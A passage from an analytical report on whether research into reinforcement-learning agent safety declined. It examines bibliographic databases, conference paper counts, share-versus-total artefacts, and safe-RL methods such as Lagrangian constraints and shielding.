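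The researchers dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date if a journal or conference later published it. This should inflate the most recent year's count and so hide a decline. Suppose a field writes 40 papers every year, releases them all as preprints, and formally publishes half of them the year after. At the end of 2020, the count for 2020 includes that year's 40 papers plus 20 moved forward from 2019. The count for 2019 has lost those 20 but gained 20 from 2018, so it is still 40. Output seems to have grown by half, though it never changed. Since the actual count fell despite this bias, something other than the dating method must have pushed it down.

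The pandemic may also have contributed to the drop. Most of the decline was in conference papers, which is consistent with that explanation, but the number of meta-safety conference papers increased. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed the field every December to help donors, reported that CHAI had spent about 20% less than planned in 2020 because of the pandemic, though some of the shortfall may have come from travel that could not take place. The database shows which formats declined but not why. A rebound in 2021 would support the pandemic explanation, but the data end too early to show one.

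Researchers might also have moved from papers to blog posts. The database contains more web items for 2020, but its coverage of them is too uneven to show a switch. A better test would be to count everything that the people who wrote the 73 papers from 2019 posted on the AI Alignment Forum in 2019 and 2020. This is still possible, because the database lists their names and the Forum is public. MIRI, one of the 17 organisations, had stopped publishing most of its research by default, but it announced that policy in 2018, so this can't easily explain a drop that began in 2020.

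Finally, the work could have moved to other institutions. Papers from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32, offsetting more than half of the 23 papers lost inside them. Riedel and Deibel raise this possibility, but they excluded outside papers from their main analysis because they had found them through a particularly noisy process, so the rise might reflect a better search.

Language models do not clearly explain the drop either, since GPT-3 came out only in mid-2020. Late discovery is probably the main reason, because it must have had some effect and few papers are missing.

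### Whose papers got into the database

Commenters on the announcement disagreed about which papers belonged in the database, a dispute that also affects any count of RL safety papers. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, objected that the database favoured well-known organisations. It included AugMix, a 2019 paper on making image classifiers more robust, but left out another 2019 robustness paper with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the list for that year. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He thought this bias was particularly unfair to junior PhD students.

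Riedel agreed that there was a bias, but towards safety organisations rather than large ones. Asking organisations for their papers and going through review articles had produced the most papers per hour of work, and there was no comparably easy way to track researchers outside those organisations. Riedel also defended omitting Hendrycks's papers, saying they were borderline under the motive rule because somebody would probably have written them even if nobody had worried about TAI.

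Steinhardt replied that the same reasoning would exclude about half of the DeepMind papers. Some of them followed up on verification work (mathematically proving that a neural network behaves as required) by university researchers whom the database had left out. He thought most of the included papers from CHAI and DeepMind would fail the test too. He suspected that people who try to judge why a paper was written end up relying on where its author works.

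He imagined MIRI working on verification without attracting much academic interest. He expected the database would include MIRI's papers, yet it had excluded the researchers who got other people working on the subject. He suggested including early papers that opened up an important line of safety research, even if their link to TAI was less direct.

Riedel accepted most of this, agreeing that the hypothetical MIRI papers should not have qualified either and that such inconsistencies were a reason to lean towards excluding the whole disputed group. Riedel found Steinhardt's alternative attractive in principle, but said neither compiler had the expertise to recognise which papers had been important. Riedel also explained that "motivated" referred to whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to TAI safety results, not to an author's altruism. Steinhardt was less worried about unfairness after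 hearing that the stricter standard would also apply to DeepMind and CHAI. They still disagreed about which work was building towards TAI safety.

Steinhardt's objection is more serious for measuring a trend. A count based on a list of organisations changes when people change jobs. If a researcher leaves OpenAI for a university and keeps studying safe exploration, their papers may disappear from the core, and RL safety will seem to shrink. Applying the motive rule more strictly would treat authors more equally, but it wouldn't add the papers that nobody had found.

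The exchange also shows that the standard for inclusion was changing. Riedel said that AugMix, which was already in the database, would probably fail if it were classified again. The papers that Riedel added after Steinhardt's complaint were likely to be removed at the next review. If the compilers judged the newest papers more strictly than the older ones, that would explain part of the 2020 drop, but the discussion gives no evidence that they did.

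### A second collection and a false decline

A larger collection appeared eighteen months later. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gathered papers, blog posts, newsletter summaries, interview transcripts, wiki entries and books. For their main analysis, they used 2,138 posts from the AI Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. The number of Forum posts kept increasing, but the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019.

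This looks like independent support for the drop in the TAI database. It isn't, because Kirchner and colleagues had built their arXiv collection on that database. The false decline arose as follows:

1. They started with the papers that Riedel and Deibel had collected by 2020. Coverage of earlier years was fairly good because Riedel and Deibel had questioned the organisations and searched several reviews.
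2. They added later papers from two other bibliographies, from a newsletter and from their own reading. They did this conservatively, since they wanted as few irrelevant papers as possible.
3. Papers from before 2020 had therefore been through two rounds of searching, while later ones had mostly been through one. Recall fell after 2019.
4. The number of papers they found each year fell with it.

The contrast with the Forum made them suspicious. They had downloaded every post there up to March 2022, except event notices, so its coverage didn't depend on anyone's bibliography.

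To look for the missing papers, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier, using the 707 alignment papers as positive examples and 1,679 other papers that those papers cited as negative examples. A language model called SPECTER turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers representing its content, and the classifier learned which patterns of numbers were typical of alignment papers. When they ran it on every paper in arXiv's artificial-intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%, the decline disappeared, and the number of arXiv papers rose as rapidly as the number of Forum posts.

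This is good evidence that the decline was an artefact, but the rise in the corrected graph is uncertain. The published collection lists 4,621 papers from the filtered section, more than six times the original 707, so the corrected graph mostly reflects the classifier's decisions. Given an alignment paper and a paper it might cite, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the classifier wrongly accepts a constant percentage of ordinary AI papers, the number of mistakes will grow as more AI papers are published.

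The episode also affects how to read the TAI database. Kirchner and colleagues searched for more papers from after 2019 and found enough to turn a fall into a rise, roughly as expected if papers are discovered late. This doesn't prove that late discovery caused the earlier drop, because their classifier applied a much looser rule than Riedel and Deibel's, regardless of which organisation a paper came from.

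### The share of work on RL agents

Kirchner and colleagues also grouped the articles by subject, which is the closest thing to a count of RL safety articles in either collection. They applied *k*-means to the same lists of numbers. This standard procedure divides items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is near the centre of its own group. They chose five groups, which they admit was partly subjective. They named each group based on its most prolific authors, then checked the name against the group's most common words.

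| Cluster | What it covers | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, typically trained with RL | 567 | 18% |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and theory | 988 | 31% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% |
| AI governance | Political, economic and military questions | 383 | 12% |
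| Value alignment | Understanding human preferences and getting AI to respect them | 670 | 21% |

The clusters contain 3,201 articles, 356 more than the Forum posts and arXiv papers in the main analysis. Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy barely affects agent alignment's share, which would still be only 20% if the correct total were 2,845.

The agent-alignment cluster is close to RL safety but not the same. Its most common words include "reward", "policy", "demonstration" and "exploration", as expected. But its most prolific authors are Sergey Levine, with 55 articles, and Pieter Abbeel, with 34, both best known for applying machine learning to robots. Some of their papers are probably about improving RL's performance rather than its safety, which would inflate the estimate. Some work on reward learning must also have ended up in the value-alignment cluster,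 which would lower the estimate. Nobody has measured either error.

Agent alignment's share also depends heavily on whether the Forum is included. Work on agents tended to appear on arXiv, while theory, governance and value alignment tended to appear on the Forum. As the Forum grew, agent alignment's share could fall even if its number of papers did not. Its share would have been higher among arXiv papers alone.

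Kirchner and colleagues chart how the clusters changed from year to year but print no yearly numbers. In the text, they say only that alignment foundations was the historical origin of the field. The chart is least reliable for agent alignment because it uses the arXiv collection from before the correction. The missing papers from after 2019 would mostly have been in applied subjects, so incomplete searching alone could make work on agents seem to decline relative to topics popular on the Forum. They checked that the five clusters stayed in place after they added the missing papers, but they left those papers uncoloured on the new map and didn't publish a corrected yearly series. Some of the added papers filled gaps between agent alignment and alignment foundations, which suggests that the original search missed relevant work near RL.

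RAFT's labelled sample of the TAI database gives another estimate. About five of its 28 examples of safety research are about RL agents, which is also 18%. The sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 36%, even if the examples were chosen at random. The agreement with Kirchner and colleagues adds less support than it seems to, because one collection grew out of the other.

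### What the yearly reviews add

Larks's annual literature review for 2019 briefly describes about 90 works and gives each a topic tag. Only one, a paper by Everitt and Hutter on agents that tamper with their own rewards, has the tag "RL". Several others study the same kind of problem but have different tags. They include Turner and colleagues' work on preventing irreversible side effects, Kosoy's method for avoiding traps by asking a human for help, and Mancuso and colleagues' study of corrupted rewards.

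Going by Larks's descriptions, at least 11 of the works are about the safety of RL agents or about reward learning, and another four arguably are. These make up 12% to 17% of the review, and most of the rest concerns forecasting, policy, philosophy and other risks. Among the 25 works tagged as technical research, the share is 44% to 60%. This is a rough count from short summaries, but it supports the common view that RL was central to technical safety research in 2019. It also shows that an 18% share of "safety research" can mislead when the total includes essays on arms control and the history of economic growth.

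Repeating the exercise for later years would require rereading the papers, because Larks changed the tags. In the 2020 review, Larks dropped "ML_safety", which had covered much of the RL work, and added "ValueLearning", "Corrigibility" and "GPT-3". The "RL" tag appears on at least three works in 2020, compared with one in 2019, but this reflects the new labels as much as any change in research. The review periods also don't match calendar years. The 2020 review covers December 2019 to November 2020, according to *A new AI x-risk podcast and reviews of the field*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter.

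Incomplete coverage is a more serious limitation. Larks wrote the reviews to help donors and focused on work relevant to extreme risks. Larks also warned that the reviews understated CHAI's output in particular, because CHAI produced too many papers to cover. CHAI specialised in inferring rewards from human behaviour, so the reviews probably miss a disproportionate share of reward-learning papers. Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter, said Larks's 2020 review starkly showed how much work the newsletter left out.

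Shah's own *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* has a different gap, because it concentrates on articles with conceptual insight and leaves out, or only links to, papers that mainly improve a measured result. It also barely covers assured autonomy, the effort to guarantee that machines such as self-driving vehicles behave safely. Much of the research on constrained RL consists of algorithms that earn more reward or break fewer limits on a benchmark, so the field could grow for years and still get little space in Shah's review.

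Larks's series then stopped. A later survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, refers to "the late Larks reviews" and organises its material by lines of research instead. It states that its categories overlap substantially, so adding up the works listed under each would count some of them twice. Joining it to the earlier reviews would put a break in the graph at the point where people say RL safety collapsed.

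### What someone could still recover

A reader could count the safety organisations' RL safety papers for each year from 2016 to 2020. Riedel and Deibel released their database as a spreadsheet, and the underlying library also contains the papers they rejected, marked as such. Applying the problem rule to both the accepted and the rejected papers would bring back relevant work that failed the motive rule. This would mean checking more than 1,500 titles and abstracts, which would probably take a few weeks. Kirchner and colleagues also published their dataset, so someone could recalculate the yearly size of the agent-alignment cluster with the missing arXiv papers included.

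Both datasets omit papers that their compilers never found. University groups with no link to a safety organisation would remain underrepresented, and they are the most likely to have kept working on safe exploration for practical reasons. Both datasets also omit MIRI's unpublished research. The frozen snapshot alone is not enough to distinguish a real drop in 2020 from late discovery of papers.

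Both collections also stop too soon to test the main claim. The TAI database ends in 2020, and the last papers in Kirchner and colleagues' collection date from the first half of 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. For the years they cover, the collections give no reliable evidence that safety researchers wrote fewer papers about RL agents.

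## Counting papers at machine-learning conferences: totals against shares

Conference programmes avoid two weaknesses of the safety researchers' collections. They run up to 2025, and they list every accepted paper regardless of author, so counts can't appear to fall just because some papers haven't been found yet. Someone still has to decide which papers are about RL or safety, and a topic's count and share can move in opposite directions.

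### Reinforcement learning as a whole

Research on making RL agents safe would probably have suffered if RL itself had faded, so it makes sense to start with the wider field. Khanbayov and Kurban used papers from ACL (language processing), CVPR (computer vision), and the general machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. For each paper, a program used the title and, where available, the authors' keywords to pick out the phrases that best matched the content. A second step merged different wordings of the same phrase under a standard label.

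| | 2017 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL papers (approximate) | 138 | 1,202 | 8.7-fold |
| All papers at the five conferences | 2,445 | 19,800 | 8.1-fold |
| RL share of all five | 5.6% | 6.1% | |
| All papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 1,308 | 12,391 | 9.5-fold |
| RL share of those three, if every RL paper appeared there | 10.6% | 9.7% | |

The number of RL papers grew slightly faster than the total for the five conferences, but this small gain depends on which conferences are counted. RL papers appear mostly at the general machine-learning conferences, and NeurIPS and ICLR alone had 831 of the 1,202 in 2025. The combined number of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew 9.5-fold, while the number at ACL and CVPR grew about 6.5-fold. RL's share of papers at the three general conferences alone fell slightly. The last row overstates this share in both years because some RL papers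 appear at ACL and CVPR.

The ACL total is also doubtful. Khanbayov and Kurban give 4,547 ACL papers for 2025, while Silva gives 1,698, although both describe their papers as main-track. Their NeurIPS and ICLR totals for that year match exactly, so the comparison with the general conferences is safer. On either comparison, RL's share of papers was about the same in 2025 as in 2017.

The years between are harder to assess because Khanbayov and Kurban show the yearly figures only in charts. They report that the number of RL papers rose every year, and faster in 2024 and 2025. This rules out a collapse in numbers, but RL's share could still have fallen temporarily because the total number of papers grew unevenly, by 11% in 2022 and 39% in 2023. If RL papers had increased by 10% in 2023, for example, RL would have lost about a fifth of its share that year, which would still be consistent with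 their description.

Their appendix gives RL as an example of a topic that is "no longer growing", which contradicts their counts. The phrase comes from a trend score, which is the ratio of a topic's recent papers to its earlier ones, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Language models had a ratio of about 300, which stretched the scale so far that RL's score rounded to zero. The scores of deep learning, robustness and interpretability also rounded to zero, even though interpretability more than quadrupled after 2022.

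### One label or a family of labels

Khanbayov and Kurban also give a much lower figure for 2025, about 595 RL papers, which counts only papers labelled exactly "reinforcement learning". The figure of 1,202 also covers related labels, including deep, offline and multi-agent RL. Counting the general label alone therefore leaves out about half of these papers.

Counting only papers labelled "reinforcement learning" can distort a trend as well as a total. As a field matures, authors tend to describe their work more specifically, so a paper that would once have been labelled "reinforcement learning" might later be labelled only "offline reinforcement learning". The count for the general label would then grow more slowly than the field. A search for RL safety papers should start from the whole family of reinforcement-learning labels, since some of these papers are likely to have their own labels,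 such as "safe reinforcement learning".

Khanbayov and Kurban suspect that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 came from papers on training language models with RL, which the family also includes. Their evidence is thin. They cite the rise of labels such as "deep reinforcement learning" and "agent reinforcement learning" at ICML, but neither label is specific about what kind of system the researchers trained.

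These counts don't separate language-model papers from other RL papers. RL had 1,202 papers in 2025 and needed about 1,118 to keep its 2017 share of 5.6%. If more than about 85 of the 1,202 (7%) were about training language models, all other RL research had a smaller share of the conferences than in 2017. For the *number* of other RL papers to have fallen since 2017, more than 1,064 (89%) would have had to be about training language models. The first condition is very likely true and the second very unlikely, so RL on agents other than language models has probably lost share at these conferences while still producing many more papers.

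Khanbayov and Kurban list offline RL, which trains an agent on recorded experience instead of live trial and error, among the topics that grew quickly up to 2022 and then levelled off. In its best year between 2023 and 2025, it had 1.6 times as many papers as in 2022, while the total for the five conferences grew 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025. Even if 2025 was that best year, offline RL had by then lost at least 29% of its 2022 share.

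### How fast safety research grew

Safety research grew far faster than RL. Silva classified papers from ten conferences as safety, ethics, reliability, or everything else. A second pass removed papers in which safety was only a side note. The figure below for 2021 and 2022 is the six-year total of 2,182 minus the counts for the other years.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
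| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold in five years, and most of the increase came after 2023. The effect on any one topic within safety follows from a short formula. A topic's share is its number of papers *n* divided by the total *N*, so

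new share ÷ old share = (growth of *n*) ÷ (growth of *N*).

With *N* growing 38-fold, a topic had to more than double every year for five years just to keep its share.

The 38-fold figure depends on how strictly Silva applied the definition. Before the second pass, safety's share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. Silva takes the steady gap as a sign that the trend is real, and safety research did grow on both measures. But adding two points raises a 0.5% share proportionally far more than a 6.4% share. On the looser measure, there were roughly 140 to 170 safety papers in 2020 and 1,600 to 1,700 in 2025, so growth was only about 10- to 12-fold. The next table uses 11-fold.

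| Change in a topic's papers, 2020 to 2025 | Part of its old share that remains (strict measure) | Part that remains (looser measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 1% | 5% |
| Stays the same | 3% | 9% |
| Triples | 8% | 27% |
| Grows tenfold | 27% | 91% |

The conferences as a whole roughly tripled over these years, so a topic whose papers tripled grew about as fast as the average topic in machine learning. On the strict measure, it still lost 92% of its share of safety research, while a topic whose papers halved lost 99%. On a chart of shares, both lines would fall almost to zero, and a reader couldn't tell which topic had grown and which had shrunk.

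RL safety's share of all safety papers mostly reflects the arrival of new safety topics, so a fall in that share is very poor evidence that people stopped working on RL safety. Dividing the number of RL safety papers by the number of RL papers would be more informative, since it would show whether RL researchers had become less interested in safety. Dividing by all accepted papers would show whether the topic was keeping up with machine learning in general.

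### Agent foundations, a topic that seemed to vanish

In Silva's data, agent foundations, the theory of how idealised agents reason and pursue goals, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Silva writes that it "almost disappeared".

Silva doesn't print the numbers of papers behind those percentages and has not yet released the data, but they can be calculated from the totals. Out of 34 safety papers, only 6 gives 17.6%, since 5 would be 14.7% and 7 would be 20.6%. Out of 1,282, only 8 rounds to 0.6%, since 7 would round to 0.5% and 9 to 0.7%. The number of papers on agent foundations therefore rose from 6 to 8.

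The six-year total supports this. Silva counts 37 papers on agent foundations between 2020 and 2025, which leaves 23 for the four middle years, or just under six a year. The subject was very small at the start and stayed about the same size while the rest of the field grew.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on agent foundations | 6 | 8 | +33% |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.09% | 0.04% | −54% |
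| Share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% | −96% |

All three rows describe the same 14 papers. The rise from 6 to 8 is too small to be meaningful, and adding or removing one paper would have changed the 2020 group's share by about three percentage points. Silva's chart marks shares from years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. The fall relative to all accepted papers is perhaps the fairest summary, since it shows that a small subject did not grow as fast as the conferences.

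A topic's share of papers can fall while its total rises. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and the related work of monitoring together fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%. By the same method, the number of papers rose from 19 in 2020 to 417 in 2025, a 22-fold increase.

RL safety could have followed either path, or it could really have shrunk. Silva's study can't show which, because it hardly counts RL safety papers.

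### Where a constrained-RL paper would go

Silva's definition of safety covers only highly capable systems, so a paper about a drone that learns to fly while staying under a crash limit would probably count as reliability or general machine learning.

An appendix nearly confirms this by listing "conservative reinforcement learning" as work that uses safety vocabulary in another sense and so belongs to general machine learning. In RL, "conservative" usually describes methods that are deliberately pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Some researchers use these methods to prevent accidents, and others only to learn better from recorded data. The exclusion is reasonable for the second use but too strict for the first.

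Silva then sorts the safety papers into 19 subdomains, none of which is safe exploration, constrained RL or reward hacking. The nearest are alignment training (398 papers), scalable oversight (113) and multi-agent safety (19). Any RL safety papers that passed the first test therefore can't be identified from the published totals.

The rules also treat older research unevenly. Interpretability research on toy models counts as safety if it yields general insight into how models work, but Silva makes no such exception for RL. Silva can therefore include a study of how a tiny network does arithmetic but would probably exclude one on how to stop a robot from breaking things. Research on resisting attacks counts as safety for language models and agents but not for narrow image classifiers, which favours RL a little and may have let in a few papers on attacking RL agents.

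If a definition of safety research centers on highly capable systems, the number of safety papers can also grow because researchers apply similar methods to different systems. A 2020 paper on learning a simulated robot's reward from human comparisons would probably count as general machine learning, while a 2023 paper that used nearly the same method on a chatbot would count as alignment training.

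Silva chose the narrow definition because AI companies use something like it in their safety policies, and the study was about whose harms such definitions leave out. The definition suits that purpose, but it is a poor choice for finding out what happened to RL safety, which the study was never meant to do.

### The same papers under a broader definition

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a definition of safety much closer to the one RL safety researchers would recognise. They drew up 114 safety keywords, including "reward hacking", "specification gaming", "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem", from surveys that cover the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, and used a language model to check the papers that matched. At twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they found 2,874 papers purely about safety and another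 609 that mixed safety with ethics.

Silva compared the two classifications by matching titles at the conferences both studies covered. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety:

- 27% were also safety papers under Silva's definition
- 31% went under reliability
- 32% went under general machine learning
- 10% went under ethics

The two studies therefore agreed on barely a quarter of these papers. The 32% comes to about 600 papers, and Silva took the example of conservative RL from this group. It is the group most likely to contain RL safety papers that only one study counted. Silva doesn't say how many of the 600 are about RL, and many must be about other subjects.

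Roytburg and Miller can't provide the missing yearly series either. They wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together, so they chart the growth of each field as a whole and don't divide safety into topics. Their data also lack the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which were not yet in the archives they used. Those two conferences supplied 43% of the papers in Silva's 2025 total. Anyone plotting Roytburg and Miller's safety paper counts without allowing for this gap could mistake it for a decline.

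Despite this disagreement, the language models applied Silva's rules fairly consistently. In a sample weighted to match the whole collection, two models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of papers at the initial screening, but they agreed only 85% of the time on whether safety was central enough to a paper for it to count. This consistency does not show that the rules capture RL safety, and changing the definition affected the results far more than changing the model.

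### Work that never reached the main programme

Conference counts also depend on which parts of the conference they cover. Silva's count and Khanbayov and Kurban's count both leave out workshops, the smaller meetings where researchers often present early or unusual work. Some RL safety research appeared in workshops in the late 2010s.

*ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes a workshop that brought together people concerned with near-term and long-term risks. The organisers divided the subject into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification, or defining what a system is for, included reward hacking, side effects and preference learning, while robustness included safe exploration. Most of the topics in *Concrete Problems* thus had a place at a major conference in 2019, but a count of main-track papers would omit the workshop's contributions unless they also appeared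 in the main track.

This omission could bias a trend in either direction. If RL safety was mostly a workshop subject in 2019 and later moved into the main programme, main-track counts would show growth even if researchers were doing no more of it. Main-track counts would also miss a collapse that happened mainly in workshops. This second bias matters more here because Byrnes's complaint is about people worried about advanced AI, and workshops like Krakovna's were among the places where they met other machine-learning researchers.

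### Counts from whole databases

Larger databases include journals and many more conferences. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives a total of about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, while Silva finds only 160 at the ten conferences from 2020 to 2022. Most of the difference comes from ETO's much broader definition and much larger corpus, so a total means little unless the definition and corpus are given with it. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that ETO had to write its own definition because no leading repository has an AI safety category and there is no widely accepted standard.

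ETO reports that safety research grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022, so yearly output roughly quadrupled. AI research as a whole more than doubled over the same years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. A safety topic that only doubled would have lost about half its share of safety research by 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that period, so it can't have caused such a loss. Blaming language models for a falling share therefore requires first checking how much of the fall had already happened.

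ETO also names some prominent, fast-growing clusters of safety research, which cover data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and detecting unfamiliar inputs. None is about RL, which suggests that RL safety was not among the most prominent parts of the broad field even before ChatGPT. But the list is a selection of highlights and doesn't show whether RL safety was shrinking.

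Later updates can't simply be joined to these figures. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* added data for 2023 and found an especially big jump in safety research that year. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the period covered from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024. ETO had also revised the underlying collection, so a change between an old figure for 2017 and a new one for 2024 could come partly from the revision. These totals also cover safety research in general, so a longer series would still not isolate work on RL.

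Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that a significant portion of the papers they reviewed focus on safe RL, citing "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore" from a chart of the most distinctive words in the titles and abstracts. The conclusion is plausible, especially since they also found a group of safe-RL terms by other means, but these words are weak evidence for it because "robust" and "control" are common in other kinds of safety research. The chart also merges all the years, so it can't show change over time.

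### What a direct count would take

Searching the conferences' websites gives a crude direct count. ICLR's search page for 2021 returns six results for "safe", four of them posters from the main conference. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* and *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* are plainly about RL. *Learning Safe Multi-agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* counts if the counting rule includes other ways of learning to control a machine. The fourth is about how confident a classifier should be in its predictions.

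Under the generous rule, three of the 859 papers accepted that year qualify, or 0.35%. ICLR accepted 3,703 papers in 2025, so about 13 would have to qualify to keep the same share. If the same search found eight in 2025, the count would have more than doubled while the share fell by nearly 40%. Fewer than three would be a fall in both the count and the share, though with numbers this small it could easily be chance.

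The search must also miss papers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an online reading list with at least 41 entries, includes the NeurIPS 2019 paper *Learner-aware Teaching: Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Preferences and Constraints*, which a search for "safe" could easily miss. The list can help measure how many relevant papers from about 2018 to 2021 a search fails to find. Counting its entries by year would be misleading, because the counts would partly reflect how diligently its compilers updated it.

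Khanbayov and Kurban's dataset is a better starting point, because they have published the topic labels, conference and year for every paper. Someone could read the titles and abstracts of every paper in the RL family to find work on safe exploration, constraints, side effects, reward hacking, reward learning or shutdown. If RL grew at a steady rate from 138 papers to 1,202, the family contains about 4,600 papers over the nine years. One person could read these titles and abstracts in a few months. It would take much less time if a language model did a first pass and people checked its decisions in early and late years.

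The same file would supply the number of RL papers and the total number of papers for each year. Finding papers that never received an RL label, such as some on learned controllers, would still require a separate search. The dataset also leaves out robotics and control engineering conferences, where many researchers working on safe machine learning publish.

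## Safe exploration and constrained learning in control and robotics venues

Safe exploration and constrained RL are the parts of RL safety research most likely to have continued in venues that AI safety datasets don't cover. Many of the engineers who work on them publish in control venues, which are conferences and journals about steering physical systems. Their papers use their own vocabulary, but a reader who knows the two main methods can recognise most of them.

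### Putting a price on danger

Many of these papers start from the constrained problem behind Safety Gym, in which a policy π (the agent's way of choosing actions) must maximise expected reward *J*(π) while keeping expected cost *C*(π) at or below a limit *d*. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It predates deep RL; Gu and colleagues cite work on simple versions from the 1980s.

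The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price, like the adjustable fine in OpenAI's self-driving example. The agent maximises

*J*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*),

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the program raises λ if the cost went over the limit and lowers it if the cost stayed under. Papers that work this way often have "Lagrangian" or "primal-dual" in the title or abstract.

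A hypothetical warehouse robot can work fast, earning 100 points a day with 10 collisions, or carefully, earning 90 points with 4 collisions. The limit is 5 collisions a day, and λ rises by 0.2 for each collision over the limit and falls by 0.2 for each collision under it.

| λ | Score when fast | Score when careful | The robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | Fast |
| 1 | 95 | 91 | Fast |
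| 2 | 90 | 92 | Careful |
| 1.8 | 91 | 91.8 | Careful |
| 1.6 | 92 | 91.6 | Fast |

After the last row, λ jumps to 2.6, and the robot settles into a cycle of five careful days and one fast one. It averages exactly 5 collisions a day, which meets the limit, but it exceeds the limit every sixth day. It also had to have collisions before λ rose enough to change its behaviour. Real training is messier because a policy changes gradually, but both weaknesses remain.

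In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call such limits soft constraints. An agent under a soft constraint can be unsafe during training, especially early on, and its final policy is usually safer but not guaranteed to be safe. They write that most safe-RL research treats safety this way, and that the approach suits settings where a mistake does no major damage. Gu and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the total cost must stay under the limit with at least a stated probability.

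### Blocking the action

Where a single mistake would be a disaster, researchers use shielding, which puts a checker between the agent and its environment. Many control engineers call the checker a safety filter. Krasowski and colleagues write it as a function φ(*s*, *a*), which equals 1 if the checker can prove that action *a* is safe in situation *s*, and 0 otherwise. The checker typically computes every situation the action could lead to and confirms that each one still leaves a safe way to continue. If its model of the system is right, it never allows a dangerous action, though it may block a harmless one.

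Suppose a drone is close to a wall, the agent wants to fly towards it at 3 metres per second, and the checker can prove safety only up to 1 metre per second. The checker can then do one of three things:

- Replace the action with a safe one, such as braking.
- Project it onto the nearest safe action, which here means flying at 1 metre per second.
- Mask the unsafe actions beforehand, so that the agent only ever chooses among speeds up to 1 metre per second.

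Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods on an inverted pendulum, a pole the agent must balance upright, and on a simulated four-rotor drone. None of the methods broke the safety limits. Replacement is the crudest of the three, but it performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Adding a small penalty each time the checker intervened improved training further.

The method applies only if the checker has a model of the system that covers every disturbance relevant to safety. Engineers often build the checker from older tools of control theory. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, that has to keep falling for the system to settle. A control barrier function is a number that stays at or above zero as long as the system remains in its safe region. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) covers the RL work that uses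 these two tools.

A paper on either method need not mention "alignment" or even "AI safety", so a search for those terms could miss it.

### What the surveys counted

Krasowski and colleagues come closest to a yearly series, though they don't present one. They searched Scopus and IEEE Xplore, an index of engineering publications, for English papers that met three conditions:

- "reinforcement learning" in the title or abstract;
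- "learning" in the title;
- a title word beginning with "safe", "verif", "formal" or "shield".

The survey found 620 papers after removing duplicates, kept 160 based on titles and abstracts, and judged after close reading that 47 offered hard safety guarantees. It was first posted in May 2022 and later revised, so the list runs into 2023. It also marks which of the 47 propose methods that don't depend on an application. Sorting the list by year of publication gives the following counts.

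| Year | General methods | Tied to an application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2020 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2022 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| 2023 (part of the year) | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The total more than tripled between 2021 and 2022. If papers appeared independently at a steady rate, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 60. Almost all of the increase came from papers on particular systems, such as cars, drones and power grids, while papers on general methods stayed at three or four a year from 2018 to 2022. At least two of the 17 papers from 2022 are by the survey's authors, who were unlikely to overlook their own work, but this explains little of the increase.

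The counts cover a small part of the field, because most safe RL uses soft constraints and so falls outside the 47. The search string also misses some relevant papers, such as *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), whose title contains neither "learning" nor any of the four safety words. That paper introduced the method that did poorly in Safety Gym's first trials. But the string excludes nearly all research on language models, so the series is cleaner than a count of every RL paper at a machine-learning conference.

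A systematic mapping of how safe-RL papers treat risk covered 72 papers from January 2017 to August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. It found no general definition of risk in the field. Some researchers counted a robot's collisions and others its failed landings, so searching for "risk" would be a poor way to find these papers.

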